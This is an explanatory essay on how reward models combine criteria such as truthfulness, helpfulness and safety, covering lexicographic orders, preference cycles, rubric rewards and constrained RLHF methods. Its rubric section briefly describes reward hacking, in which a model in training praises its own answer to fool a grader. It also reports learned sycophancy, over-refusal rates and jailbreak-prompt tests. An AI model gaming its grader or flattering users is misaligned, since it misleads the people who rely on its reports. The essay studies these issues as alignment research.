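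The same can happen with human annotators and a strict priority order. The order settles how to weigh truthfulness against helpfulness, but each annotator must still judge which answer is more truthful. Developers can test this by including pairs whose flaws experts have already identified. If B and C were such a pair, an even split among annotators would be better than all of them choosing C, because it would at least give developers a reason to look again.

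## What a single reward score can learn from a priority order

A reward model might be unable to learn a priority order even if annotators applied it perfectly. The model ranks answers by giving each one a single number, and only some priority orders can be represented that way.

### A strict order as a steep weighted sum

If ratings have a fixed number of levels, a weighted sum can reproduce any strict order. Let the reward be

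$$r = w\,t + h,$$

where *t* is truthfulness, *h* is helpfulness and *w* is the weight on truthfulness. On a five-level scale, two answers differ by at most four points on helpfulness. A one-point lead in truthfulness has to outweigh all four, so *w* must be more than 4. With *w* = 5, the painkiller answers A, B and C get 26, 23 and 20, which matches the strict order.

A third criterion needs another, larger weight. Weights of 25, 5 and 1 work because one point on the top criterion adds 25, while the largest possible lead on the other two, 4 points on each, adds 4 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 24. With *m* levels and *K* criteria, the weights *m*^(*K*−1), …, *m*, 1 always work. Decimal place values work the same way, which is why 300 is larger than 299 even though its last two digits are smaller.

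But the reward model has to learn these weights from comparisons, and easy comparisons don't determine them. Any *w* above 2 ranks the three painkiller answers correctly. A model with *w* = 3, however, would also prefer an answer with 3 for truthfulness and 5 for helpfulness to one with 4 and 1, which violates the strict order. Only pairs with a small gap in truthfulness and a large opposite gap in helpfulness expose this mistake.

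Steep weights also give the lower criteria little influence on the reward. With weights of 25, 5 and 1, the reward runs from 31 to 155, so one point on the third criterion moves it by less than 1% of the range. An error of 0.04 points in the model's estimate of the top criterion moves the reward by the same amount.

### Why continuous criteria have no score

If criteria can take any value instead of five levels, no weight is steep enough. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits the economist Gérard Debreu with a stronger result from 1954: no score of any kind can represent a strict order over continuous criteria. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, writes out a general version of the argument. For truthfulness and helpfulness it runs as follows:

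1. Suppose such a score exists. For every level of truthfulness, take one unhelpful answer and one helpful answer at exactly that level.
2. The helpful answer must score higher, so the two scores mark the ends of an interval.
3. At any higher level of truthfulness, even the unhelpful answer must outscore both of these. The intervals for different levels therefore never overlap.
4. Every interval contains a fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each level of truthfulness gets a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so there aren't enough fractions to go round, and the score cannot exist.

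Mandler explains that, to get around this, the economist Chipman proposed in 1960 to represent such preferences by an ordered list of scores, one per criterion, and to compare two options by the first score on which they differ.

The theorem may seem irrelevant to annotators who use five levels. But reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, and averages can take almost any value. Suppose a chatbot can answer the painkiller question in a safe style that always gets 5 for truthfulness and 1 for helpfulness. It can also answer in a fuller style that gets 5 for helpfulness but loses one point of truthfulness with probability *p*. The fuller style gains four points of helpfulness and loses *pw* on average, so it earns the higher reward whenever

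$$p < \frac{4}{w}.$$

With *w* = 5, training favours the fuller style at any risk below 80%, even though the same weight ranks each individual pair of answers correctly. A designer who puts average truthfulness strictly first would accept no risk. Raising *w* to 100 lowers the limit to 4%, but no finite weight brings it to zero. This may be desirable, since few people would want a chatbot to give up all its helpfulness to avoid a one-in-a-million error.

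### How exceptions create cycles

Orders with exceptions, like the one in OpenAI's instructions, are harder for a single reward score to represent, because some readings of "slightly" produce circular preferences. If annotators ignore truthfulness gaps of one point, they can prefer B to A and C to B for helpfulness, but A to C for truthfulness, because the gap between A and C is two points. No ranking of the three answers fits all three preferences.

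Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder and gave an example with the same structure. An employer cares most about intelligence, but because the test scores are unreliable, the employer ignores small differences in them and chooses by experience instead. Suppose three applicants rise in intelligence and fall in experience, and only the first and third differ enough in intelligence for it to count. The employer then prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Truthfulness ratings are also unreliable, so ignoring small differences in them is just as sensible.

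If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss for one round of comparisons is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(r_B - r_A) - \log\sigma(r_C - r_B) - \log\sigma(r_A - r_C).$$

The three gaps in this formula always add up to zero, so increasing one means decreasing at least one other. The loss is convex, so a wrong prediction raises the loss more than an equally confident right one lowers it. The best fit therefore makes all three gaps zero. Each comparison then has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, the same as predicting 50%.

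| Scores for A, B and C | Labels predicted correctly | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | None, since all answers tie | 0.69 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.92 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 of 3 | 0.92 |

No strict ranking can match more than two of the three labels. The last two rows have the same loss, although one ranking is the reverse of the other and matches fewer labels, so the developers can't use the loss to choose between them.

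The tie depends on how often each pair appears in the data. If annotators see A with C only half as often as the other two pairs, the best fit puts C above B and B above A, each by about 0.53 points. The reward model then gives its highest score to C, the answer with the dangerous ibuprofen advice, because the data contain too few of the comparisons in which C loses. Datasets with two answers per prompt can't contain a complete cycle, but the conflict can still arise across prompts because a reward model has to score similar answers to similar questions.

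Softening the threshold would still allow cycles. Tversky studied rules that transform the gap on each criterion and add up the results. With three or more criteria, such a rule avoids cycles for all possible options only if every transformation is linear, which makes the rule a weighted sum. If the rule gives small gaps proportionally less weight than large ones, even smoothly, some set of options will produce a cycle. With two criteria, the transformations can be nonlinear as long as they have the same shape.

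The Bradley–Terry fit can also misrank answers when the majority preferences contain no cycle, if the log-odds don't add up as a single score requires. In one of Xing's examples, annotators prefer the best answer to the second-best 60% of the time and to the worst 60% of the time, but prefer the second-best to the worst 88% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but the fit ranks the second-best answer first.

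### Do people choose in cycles?

Tversky also tested whether people follow such rules. In the first experiment, participants chose between gambles, such as a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 or an 8 in 24 chance of $4.75. They saw the odds only as the coloured part of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Many chose the larger prize when the odds were close and the better odds when the odds were far apart. Of eight participants, six chose in cycles, and for five the pattern was statistically significant.

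In the second experiment, 15 students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Their choices formed a cycle in 31% of the triples of applicants, while consistent but noisy preferences would have produced about 20%. None of the students had noticed the cycles. When one saw them in his own choices, he said he must have made a mistake.

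These experiments show that cycles can happen, but they don't show that cycles are common. Tversky selected participants who had already shown signs of the pattern in a first session, and in the second experiment he fitted the applicants' scores to each group's threshold. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that the conclusion remained controversial because the statistical analysis did not allow participants to have different true orders. In four later studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the predicted cycles and that most combined the attributes instead of considering them one at a time.

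This favours asking annotators for overall preferences. Annotators who weigh the criteria as they like will probably seldom produce this kind of cycle, whereas those told to ignore small gaps can produce it just by following the instructions. But the participants compared gambles with two attributes, which are much simpler than long answers.

The one measurement from chatbots suggests that cycles are a small part of the data. In the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed, 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic, while sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. However, those votes ranked whole language models, and averaging over many prompts could hide larger cycles among individual answers.

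### Noise at the top crowds out the rest

A strict order doesn't cause cycles when annotators apply it perfectly, but it is sensitive to errors on the first criterion. Suppose two answers are equally truthful and one is more helpful. The more helpful one should always win, but helpfulness only gets a say if the annotator rates the two as tied on truthfulness. Suppose this happens 40% of the time, and the annotator otherwise favours either answer equally often by mistake. The more helpful answer then wins

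$$0.4 + \frac{0.6}{2} = 70\%$$

of the comparisons. The size of its advantage makes no difference. Whether it is a little more helpful or vastly more helpful, the Bradley–Terry fit puts it ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, ahead.

A tie rate of 40% is not very pessimistic. If annotators give the right truthfulness rating 60% of the time and otherwise miss by one point, equally often in either direction, two equally truthful answers will tie only 44% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A third criterion has even less influence because it matters only when the first two both tie. If each ties 40% of the time, the third decides 16% of comparisons, and an answer that is better only on that criterion wins 58% of the time.

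Designers can get more ties by ignoring small gaps, but that brings back the cycles. They can also use fewer levels, such as a yes-or-no question about errors. This cannot cause a cycle if each answer gets its level independently of the other, but real differences within a level no longer count.

Noise also distorts the size of the gaps. Comparison labels show how large a gap is only through how often annotators disagree, and annotators disagree most when truthfulness is hard to judge. An obvious but trivial error, such as a wrong year in a drug's history, can therefore produce a larger gap than a subtle and dangerous one.

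Xing used data from 25 people, who made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, to measure how much a single label reveals about the size of a difference. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer to a target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took about 2.2 seconds over ties and 1.4 seconds over the clearest differences. Annotation software could easily record response times, although slow responses may also come from long texts or interruptions.

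### Mixing two priority orders

So far all annotators have followed the same order. But developers may merge labels from projects with different instructions. OpenAI, for example, put helpfulness first when collecting training data for InstructGPT, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating it.

Suppose 60% of the labels put truthfulness first and 40% put helpfulness first. The first group ranks the painkiller answers A, B, C, and the second ranks them C, B, A. A then beats B, B beats C, and A beats C in 60% of comparisons each. A single score can't reproduce all three figures under the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B and B beats C at odds of 1.5 to 1, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time. The best fit places A and B about 0.27 apart in score, and B and C the same distance apart. It predicts 57% for these two pairs and 63% for A against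 C.

When annotators disagree, a single reward score learns the majority's ranking, with narrow gaps between the answers' scores. From the scores alone, developers can't tell whether all annotators find the answers similar or two groups strongly disagree.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a problem of *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input. The criterion an annotator put first is one example, and the annotator's identity, income or mood can also be hidden context. They prove that if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, an answer's average win rate against the others. The name comes from a voting rule in which candidates earn points for every rival they beat.

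The proof rests on one property of the best fit. For each answer *a*, the predicted wins add up to the observed wins:

$$\sum_{c \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_{c \neq a} P(a \succ c).$$

If the left side were smaller than the right, raising *a*'s score would reduce the loss, and if it were larger, lowering the score would. Since the left side grows with *a*'s score, an answer with more observed wins must get a higher score. (The theorem also covers a version of the loss with a small penalty on large scores.)

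This makes the ranking depend on which other answers are in the data. Suppose the developers add an answer D that scores 2 on both criteria, and keep the 60–40 mix of labels. D loses every comparison with B and C, but the annotators who put helpfulness first prefer it to A.

| Answer | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average win rate without D | Average win rate with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 60% | 60% |
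| B | 4 | 3 | 50% | 67% |
| C | 3 | 5 | 40% | 60% |
| D | 2 | 2 | – | 13% |

Adding a poor answer to the data moves B from second place to first, although no annotator has changed their mind about A, B or C. Many people would welcome this result, but a different poor answer could have helped C instead.

Regression on ratings doesn't have this weakness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it predicts each answer's average rating, whatever other answers are in the data, and it also reflects how strongly people feel. In their example, most users of a college advice chatbot are well off and slightly prefer not to read about grants for poor students, while a minority needs the information badly. Comparisons favour leaving it out, but average ratings could favour including it. They also prove that no method can always recover these averages from comparisons alone. But giving weight to strong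 feelings can let a few people with extreme views dominate.

Several consistent orders can combine into a cycle. Earlier, a strict order with error as the first criterion ranked the painkiller answers A, C, B. Putting possible harm to the reader first gave B, A, C, and putting helpfulness first gives C, B, A. If a third of the annotators follow each order, B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, each in two-thirds of comparisons. This is the same cycle that the exception produced, and the best fit again gives all three answers equal scores.

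A more capable reward model would not necessarily solve this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from failing to tell answers apart, and it shrinks as the model represents answers in more detail. The other comes from comparisons that no single score can fit consistently, and it grows because the added detail exposes more of them.

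Even a single AI annotator may not follow one consistent ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models make repeated choices about jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. The models' choices were more inconsistent than any single ranking with random noise could explain, even when the prompt and order of presentation stayed the same. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better, though one ranking was enough for some models and tasks.

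### Mixing criteria in practice

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on Anthropic's public data, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each set of labels separately and on both together. They gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into helping with something harmful, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer higher.

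| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model trained on both sets often let a harmful answer win because it was more helpful. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores instead of one. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because its labels conflict. The researchers then judged each answer by the 1st percentile of its range. Judging by the average instead gave a worse result than the ordinary model (32.1%), so the improvement came from using the low end of the range, not simply from predicting a range.

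The method is useful when nobody recorded which criterion an annotator used. If the developers know the criterion behind each label, they can train a separate model for each criterion, but they then have to combine the scores. The experiment doesn't test the Borda theorem directly, because Anthropic collected the two sets of labels in separate projects and annotators probably judged few pairs on both criteria.

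### Learning several ordered scores

Another approach is to replace the single score with an ordered list of scores, much like the one Chipman proposed. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) developed LORI, an algorithm that learns such a list from comparisons without needing separate labels for each criterion.

For each score *r_i*, LORI also learns a threshold *ε_i*, below which a difference hardly counts. The probability that *y* is significantly better than *y′* on that score is

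$$P(y \succ_i y') = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,(r_i(y) - r_i(y') - \varepsilon_i)\big),$$

where *α_i* controls how consistently people choose. The probability that *y* is significantly worse has the same form with the two answers swapped. Whatever remains is the probability of a tie. The first score decides unless it ties, then the second decides unless it ties, and so on:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_{i} P(y \succ_i y') \prod_{j<i} P(y \equiv_j y').$$

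This formula is smooth, so the algorithm can adjust the scores and thresholds together by gradient descent, as in ordinary reward model training.

LORI can represent the painkiller cycle with truthfulness as the first score, with a threshold of 1.5 points, and helpfulness as the second, with a threshold of 0.5. If people choose consistently, B beats A and C beats B on helpfulness, but A beats C on truthfulness because its two-point lead exceeds the first threshold.

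Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts wanted first to keep a patient's average white blood cell count above a safe level, and only then to shrink the tumour. After training on 1,000 comparisons between treatment histories, LORI predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly, compared with 89.1% for a single score. A treatment policy trained with LORI's scores also beat one trained with the single score in about 69% of comparisons, though this figure varied widely between runs.

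The test favoured LORI because the researchers generated the preferences with LORI's own formula. In a second simulation, where the experts used a weighted sum instead, the two methods predicted almost equally well (96.9% for LORI and 97.0% for the single score). LORI's extra flexibility therefore barely worsened its predictions when a single score was enough.

The researchers then applied LORI to 2.45 million comparisons implied by decisions about who received a donor liver in the United States. They described each possible match by the patient's need, based on expected survival without a transplant, and by the benefit, the extra days the patient could expect to live with this organ. A single score traded one for the other at a constant rate, with one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit. LORI instead ranked need above benefit, so if two patients' need differed by more than about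 65 days, no benefit could make up for the difference.

This matches how the system works, which is to offer organs to the sickest patients first and then let clinicians decline an offer to wait for a better match. LORI recovered this order from the choices alone, which suggests that developers could use a similar method to check whether annotators apply a priority order. But the researchers had already chosen need and benefit as the inputs. A reward model for text would have to learn the criteria too, and the first score it learned might reflect length instead of truthfulness.

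Scores lower in the priority order improve predictions less. In another simulation, preferences depended on ten ordered scores, but LORI's predictions stopped improving after the seventh. The tenth score matters only when the first nine all tie, so its effect is too small to distinguish from noise.

### Models that allow cycles

More recent work tries to represent cycles directly. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that the Bradley–Terry model cannot capture a three-way cycle and proposes an alternative to the single reward. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that even reward models with several criteria usually add up the scores at the end, which also rules out cycles. Models that read both answers and predict the winner can represent cycles, but they have to judge pairs instead of single answers, so ranking ten answers takes 45 judgements instead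 of ten scores.

Developers who represent a cycle correctly still have to decide which answer the chatbot should give. For the simulated cancer patients, Hüyük and colleagues used a training algorithm that optimizes the objectives in order of priority. Other researchers treat the choice as a game between two players who each pick an answer, and train the generative model to play it as well as possible. In the painkiller cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to pick each answer a third of the time, so one user in three would be told to add ibuprofen.

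## Turning separate labels into one reward

Developers who have a separate score for each criterion can avoid cycles, because any formula that combines an answer's scores into one number puts all the answers in a consistent order. But they still have to resolve the conflict between truthfulness and helpfulness when they choose the formula, and their choice then applies to every pair of answers.

With *t* for truthfulness and *h* for helpfulness, four simple rules give the painkiller answers these rewards:

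| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, 5 to 1 | 5*t* + *h* | 26 | 23 | 20 | A |
| Threshold | *h* if *t* is at least 4, otherwise reject | 1 | 3 | rejected | B |
| Equal sum | *t* + *h* | 6 | 7 | 8 | C |
| Product of scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | (*t* − 1)/4 × (*h* − 1)/4 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 | C |

The numbers in a rule matter as much as the choice of rule. Lowering the truthfulness threshold from 5 to 3, for example, changes the winner from A to C.

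### Weighted sums

The weights in a weighted sum set how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. If truthfulness has five times the weight of helpfulness, one point of truthfulness offsets five points of helpfulness. Two responses rated on a five-level scale can differ by at most four points in helpfulness, so this weighting ranks them the same way as a strict priority order with truthfulness first.

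Developers can set the weights by hand or estimate them from preferences. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did both in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's constitution, a document about how its Claude models should behave, into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. Their experiments used the 89 that varied enough to matter or that they wanted to adjust. The language model they were going to train scored candidate answers on each criterion. It then read the constitution and ranked the candidates by repeatedly choosing the best of those that remained.

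To get weights from these rankings, the researchers fitted a linear Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. If *R* is the set of answers still available at some step, the probability of choosing *y* is

$$P(y \mid R) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta^{\top}\phi(x,y)\right)}{\sum_{y' \in R} \exp\left(\beta^{\top}\phi(x,y')\right)},$$

where φ(*x, y*) is the list of criterion scores and β the list of weights. The reward is the weighted sum β·φ. With two answers left, the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry.

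Weights fitted to rankings can reproduce the faults of whoever did the ranking. Weights fitted to rankings by the model Gemma 3 12B rewarded sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could see this because sycophancy had its own weight, and they added a penalty. After training, the model's rating of a text depended much less on whether the user said they liked it.

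The researchers also tested what happens when developers change their minds about a conflict. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF where the more helpful of two answers was also less safe, and added a refusal and a softened version of the more harmful answer as candidates. For 1,000 prompts, they picked the candidate with the highest reward and trained the model on it, then repeated this with more weight on helpfulness. As the weight rose, all three models became more helpful and more harmful, even on categories of harm left out of training.

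Gaebler and colleagues scored the candidates once and reused the scores for every setting, so no one had to relabel anything. This is good evidence for the main expected benefit of separate ratings, though the scores came from AI judges and the models learned only from a fixed pool of answers. In reinforcement learning, a model can keep searching for answers that exploit the formula, and the researchers leave open how well the weights would work in that case.

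### When a good score hides a failure

C scores highest when all criteria are weighted equally and summed, because its thoroughness makes up for its bad advice about ibuprofen. This is called compensation, and a long list of criteria gives an answer more ways to offset a low score.

Such lists, or rubrics, have become a common source of rewards. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, used a different rubric for each prompt, with about 10 criteria for everyday prompts and 18 for expert questions in science and mathematics. A language model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is

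$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k},$$

where *g_k* is the mark and *w_k* the weight. A negative weight penalises an answer for doing something undesirable.

However, a harmful answer can still outscore a safe one if the penalty is too small. Suppose a rubric for the painkiller question offers ten points for useful content and takes off four for recommending ibuprofen. An answer like C that earns all ten still gets a reward of 0.6, while a safe answer that earns only five points gets 0.5. To make sure that C never beats an empty answer, the penalty must be at least ten. Developers could instead add a veto, which sets the whole reward to zero if the answer fails a critical criterion. C would then get zero however detailed it was, but so would a good answer that the grader wrongly marked as failing a critical criterion.

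A model in training also learns tricks that the designers of a fixed rubric did not expect, such as praising its own answer as relevant so that the grader marks it as relevant. Rezaei and colleagues therefore had a language model compare answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version, and write new criteria based on the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. But the new criteria all have positive weights, so they can dilute the penalties. If they raise the available points from 10 to 20, the four-point penalty for ibuprofen falls from 40% to 20% of the maximum reward.

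### Thresholds and switches

A threshold prevents compensation below a certain level. That is how it can make B the sole winner, which no weighted sum can do.

Developers can apply a threshold while the chatbot is in use by discarding candidate answers that a safety model scores too low. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) cites the work on LaMDA, a 2022 Google chatbot, as an early example of such filters. A filter can stop a bad answer from reaching the user, but it doesn't train the chatbot to write better ones.

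Meta built a related rule into the training of the chatbot that Touvron, Martin and colleagues presented in *Llama 2* (2023). It had one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. According to blotlib's *An open assistant that knows when to say no*, a summary of that work, training switched between the two:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt looks risky or } r_{\text{safety}} < \tau, \\ r_{\text{helpful}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

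This can be applied to the painkiller answers by using truthfulness in place of safety. If a medical question counts as risky, only truthfulness matters and A wins. OpenAI's instructions for the InstructGPT evaluations had the same effect, because the exception did not apply to medical advice.

If the prompt does not count as risky and the threshold τ is 4, A and B pass, so their rewards are their helpfulness scores, 1 and 3. C fails, so its reward is its truthfulness score, which is also 3. C therefore ties with B and beats A, despite being the only answer that failed. A switch reliably excludes failing answers only if their safety scores are lower than the helpfulness scores of the answers that pass. Developers can arrange this by setting a low threshold or subtracting a large constant from every failing score.

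With any safety threshold, an answer that barely passes counts as much as one that passes easily. But near the threshold, a tiny change in an answer's safety score can change which answer wins, so noise in the safety scores does the most harm there.

### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI avoids a sharp threshold in its safe-completions training, which it used for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

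$$r = h \times s.$$

The safety score *s* is 1 if an answer fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 if it severely or definitely violates the policy, and something in between if the violation is minor or borderline. An answer with a safety score of 0 gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked. It can also be high if the answer explains a refusal well and offers safe alternatives. Otherwise, a refusal would get almost no reward, and training would do little to favor it over a dangerous answer.

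In the painkiller example, the product rules out A because its rescaled helpfulness is zero. C wins because its truthfulness is still 0.5. If the scorers treated the ibuprofen advice as a severe violation and gave it zero, C's reward would also be zero, and B would win. A product therefore rules out an answer only if the scorers give it zero on some criterion. Otherwise, a high score on one criterion can still make up for a low score on another. An answer with 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets the same reward as one with the scores the other way round.

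Yuan and colleagues tested the approach by training two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. One learned to either comply or refuse, and the other learned safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, the safe-completion version was safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

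Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Measure | Trained to refuse | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The reviewers also preferred safe completions when they had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgement. So OpenAI trained with separate scores but used an overall preference to check the balance between them.

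These gains may not be due to the multiplication, because the safe-completion version also learned from different example answers, including partial answers that leave out dangerous detail. A weighted sum with the same examples and the same broad definition of helpfulness might have done just as well.

### Limits on the average

Instead of setting weights, developers can set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. Safe RLHF, whose annotators agreed more often on the separate criteria than on a combined preference, uses the Lagrangian method for this. It turns the limit into a price:

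$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] - \tau\right),$$

where θ stands for the chatbot's parameters, *r* is the helpfulness reward, *c* is a cost model's score for harm and τ is the limit on the average cost. When the average cost is above the limit, training raises the price λ, and harmful answers become less rewarding. When it is below, λ falls, though never below zero. At any moment the chatbot is maximising a weighted sum, but the weight adjusts itself.

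For the painkiller question, let the cost be 4 − *t*, so that A, B and C have costs of −1, 0 and 1, and let the limit on the average cost be zero. If λ is below 2, C gets the highest combined reward, and the average cost rises above the limit. If λ is above 2, A gets the highest combined reward, and the average cost falls below the limit. Training therefore pushes λ towards 2, where all three answers get the same combined reward.

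A chatbot that always gives B meets this limit with an average helpfulness of 3. So does a chatbot that gives A to half its users and C to the other half, even though half its users get a dangerous tip. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem "safety compensation" and replaces the average with a stricter measure of safety. In the paper's experiments, this prevented the problem in two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B.

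A limit on the average has a statistical problem too. Developers can only estimate the average from a sample of answers, so a model may seem to meet the limit by luck. Chittepu and colleagues address this with HC-RLHF, short for high-confidence safe RLHF:

1. They split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. They train the chatbot under a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the costs to their average.
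3. They generate answers to the *m* test prompts and calculate an upper bound on the true average cost:

$$U = \bar{c} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}}{\sqrt{m}}\; t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}.$$

Here *c̄* and *σ̂* are the average and standard deviation of the test costs, and the last factor comes from Student's *t* distribution. The algorithm returns the model if *U* is within the limit and "No Solution Found" otherwise. The probability that it returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which developers choose in advance, for example 10%.

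The proof assumes that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test and that the sample average is normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples. The guarantee covers only the average, so it permits the chatbot that alternates between A and C if its average cost is low enough.

A more serious difficulty is that a cost of zero may not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. Safe RLHF trains its cost model with extra terms that push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below. HC-RLHF leaves these out and uses only the Bradley–Terry loss, which stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount. Because that loss doesn't set the boundary at zero, a guarantee that the average cost is below zero does not by itself mean that the answers are safe on average.

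The experiments were encouraging but small. In 30 trials with δ set to 10%, HC-RLHF never returned a model over the limit, which is barely enough to show a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. Every model passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well the test rejects models that are over the limit. With GPT-4 as the judge on 100 new prompts, a Llama model trained with HC-RLHF beat one trained with Safe RLHF on helpfulness in 55% of comparisons and lost in 30%. On harmlessness, it won 46% and lost 29%.

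### Imposing a priority order on existing labels

Developers can also apply a priority order to separate labels by choosing a new winner for each pair, then training on the winners as if annotators had picked them. Two versions of the idea need only a safe-or-unsafe label for each answer and a comparison on each criterion used:

| Pair | Safe-first relabelling | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers safe | The more helpful answer wins | The more helpful answer wins |
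| One answer safe | The safe answer wins | The safe answer wins |
| Both answers unsafe | The less harmful answer wins | The pair is dropped |

If "safe" means a truthfulness score of at least 4, both versions rank the painkiller answers B, A, C.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove in *SafeDPO* that their version is equivalent to a hard limit, under which the ideal model never gives an unsafe answer. They give every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity and leave the other rewards unchanged. A safe answer then always beats an unsafe one, which is what swapping the labels achieves, and two safe answers are still compared on helpfulness. Pairs of unsafe answers are useless because the ideal model gives neither. The proof requires correct safety labels and an original model that has some minimum chance of giving a safe answer to every prompt.

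Kim and colleagues also add a margin that pushes safe and unsafe answers further apart during training, and prove that it does not change the ideal model. *BSO* (2026) still classes the margin as a heuristic because it does not follow from the training objective. *BSO* also describes C-DPO, which relabels pairs by the weighted sum *r* − λ*c*, so a harmful answer can win if it is helpful enough.

Safe-first relabelling comes from Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, who used it as a simple baseline for their own method. They train separate models to be helpful, unhelpful, harmless and harmful. Subtracting the parameters of the unhelpful model from those of the helpful one gives a "preference vector" for helpfulness, and they get one for harmlessness in the same way. Developers can then add any amount of either vector to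 the original model without further training. Results for Llama 3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge, were:

| Method | Helpfulness (1–10) | Harmlessness (1–10) | Refusals of harmless questions | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-first relabelling | 5.60 | 6.53 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% | 4 hours |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |

Putting safety first in the labels produced the least safe of the three models, and the one least likely to refuse a harmless question. This result can't be attributed to the labelling rule, because the training methods differ too much. In Safe RLHF, the chatbot writes new answers and is penalised for harmful ones, while training on the relabelled pairs only teaches it to prefer one existing answer to another. On an automatic measure of toxic language, however, safety-first relabelling did slightly better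 than both other methods.

### Priority through chosen pairs

*SafeDPO* and safe-first relabelling start from a safe-or-unsafe label. *SPA* (Self-Priority Alignment; Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) applies a strict order to finer scores and uses no human labels. It aims to optimise harmlessness or honesty first, then helpfulness without giving up any of the first criterion. The usual guarantees of such lexicographic optimisation don't hold for anything as complex as a language model, so Huang and colleagues approximate it through their choice of training pairs.

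The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores each one on both criteria, and uses the scores to write an improved answer. The researchers keep the results only if the improved answer beats all the others on both criteria and the scores don't vary too much. They then form pairs of answers and pick each winner by the strict order.

On the SafeRLHF prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, this raised Llama 3.1-8B's harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 out of 10 and its helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. On a different set of prompts, WildGuard, its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. A strict order would be expected to produce this trade-off, but both scores rose on a third set.

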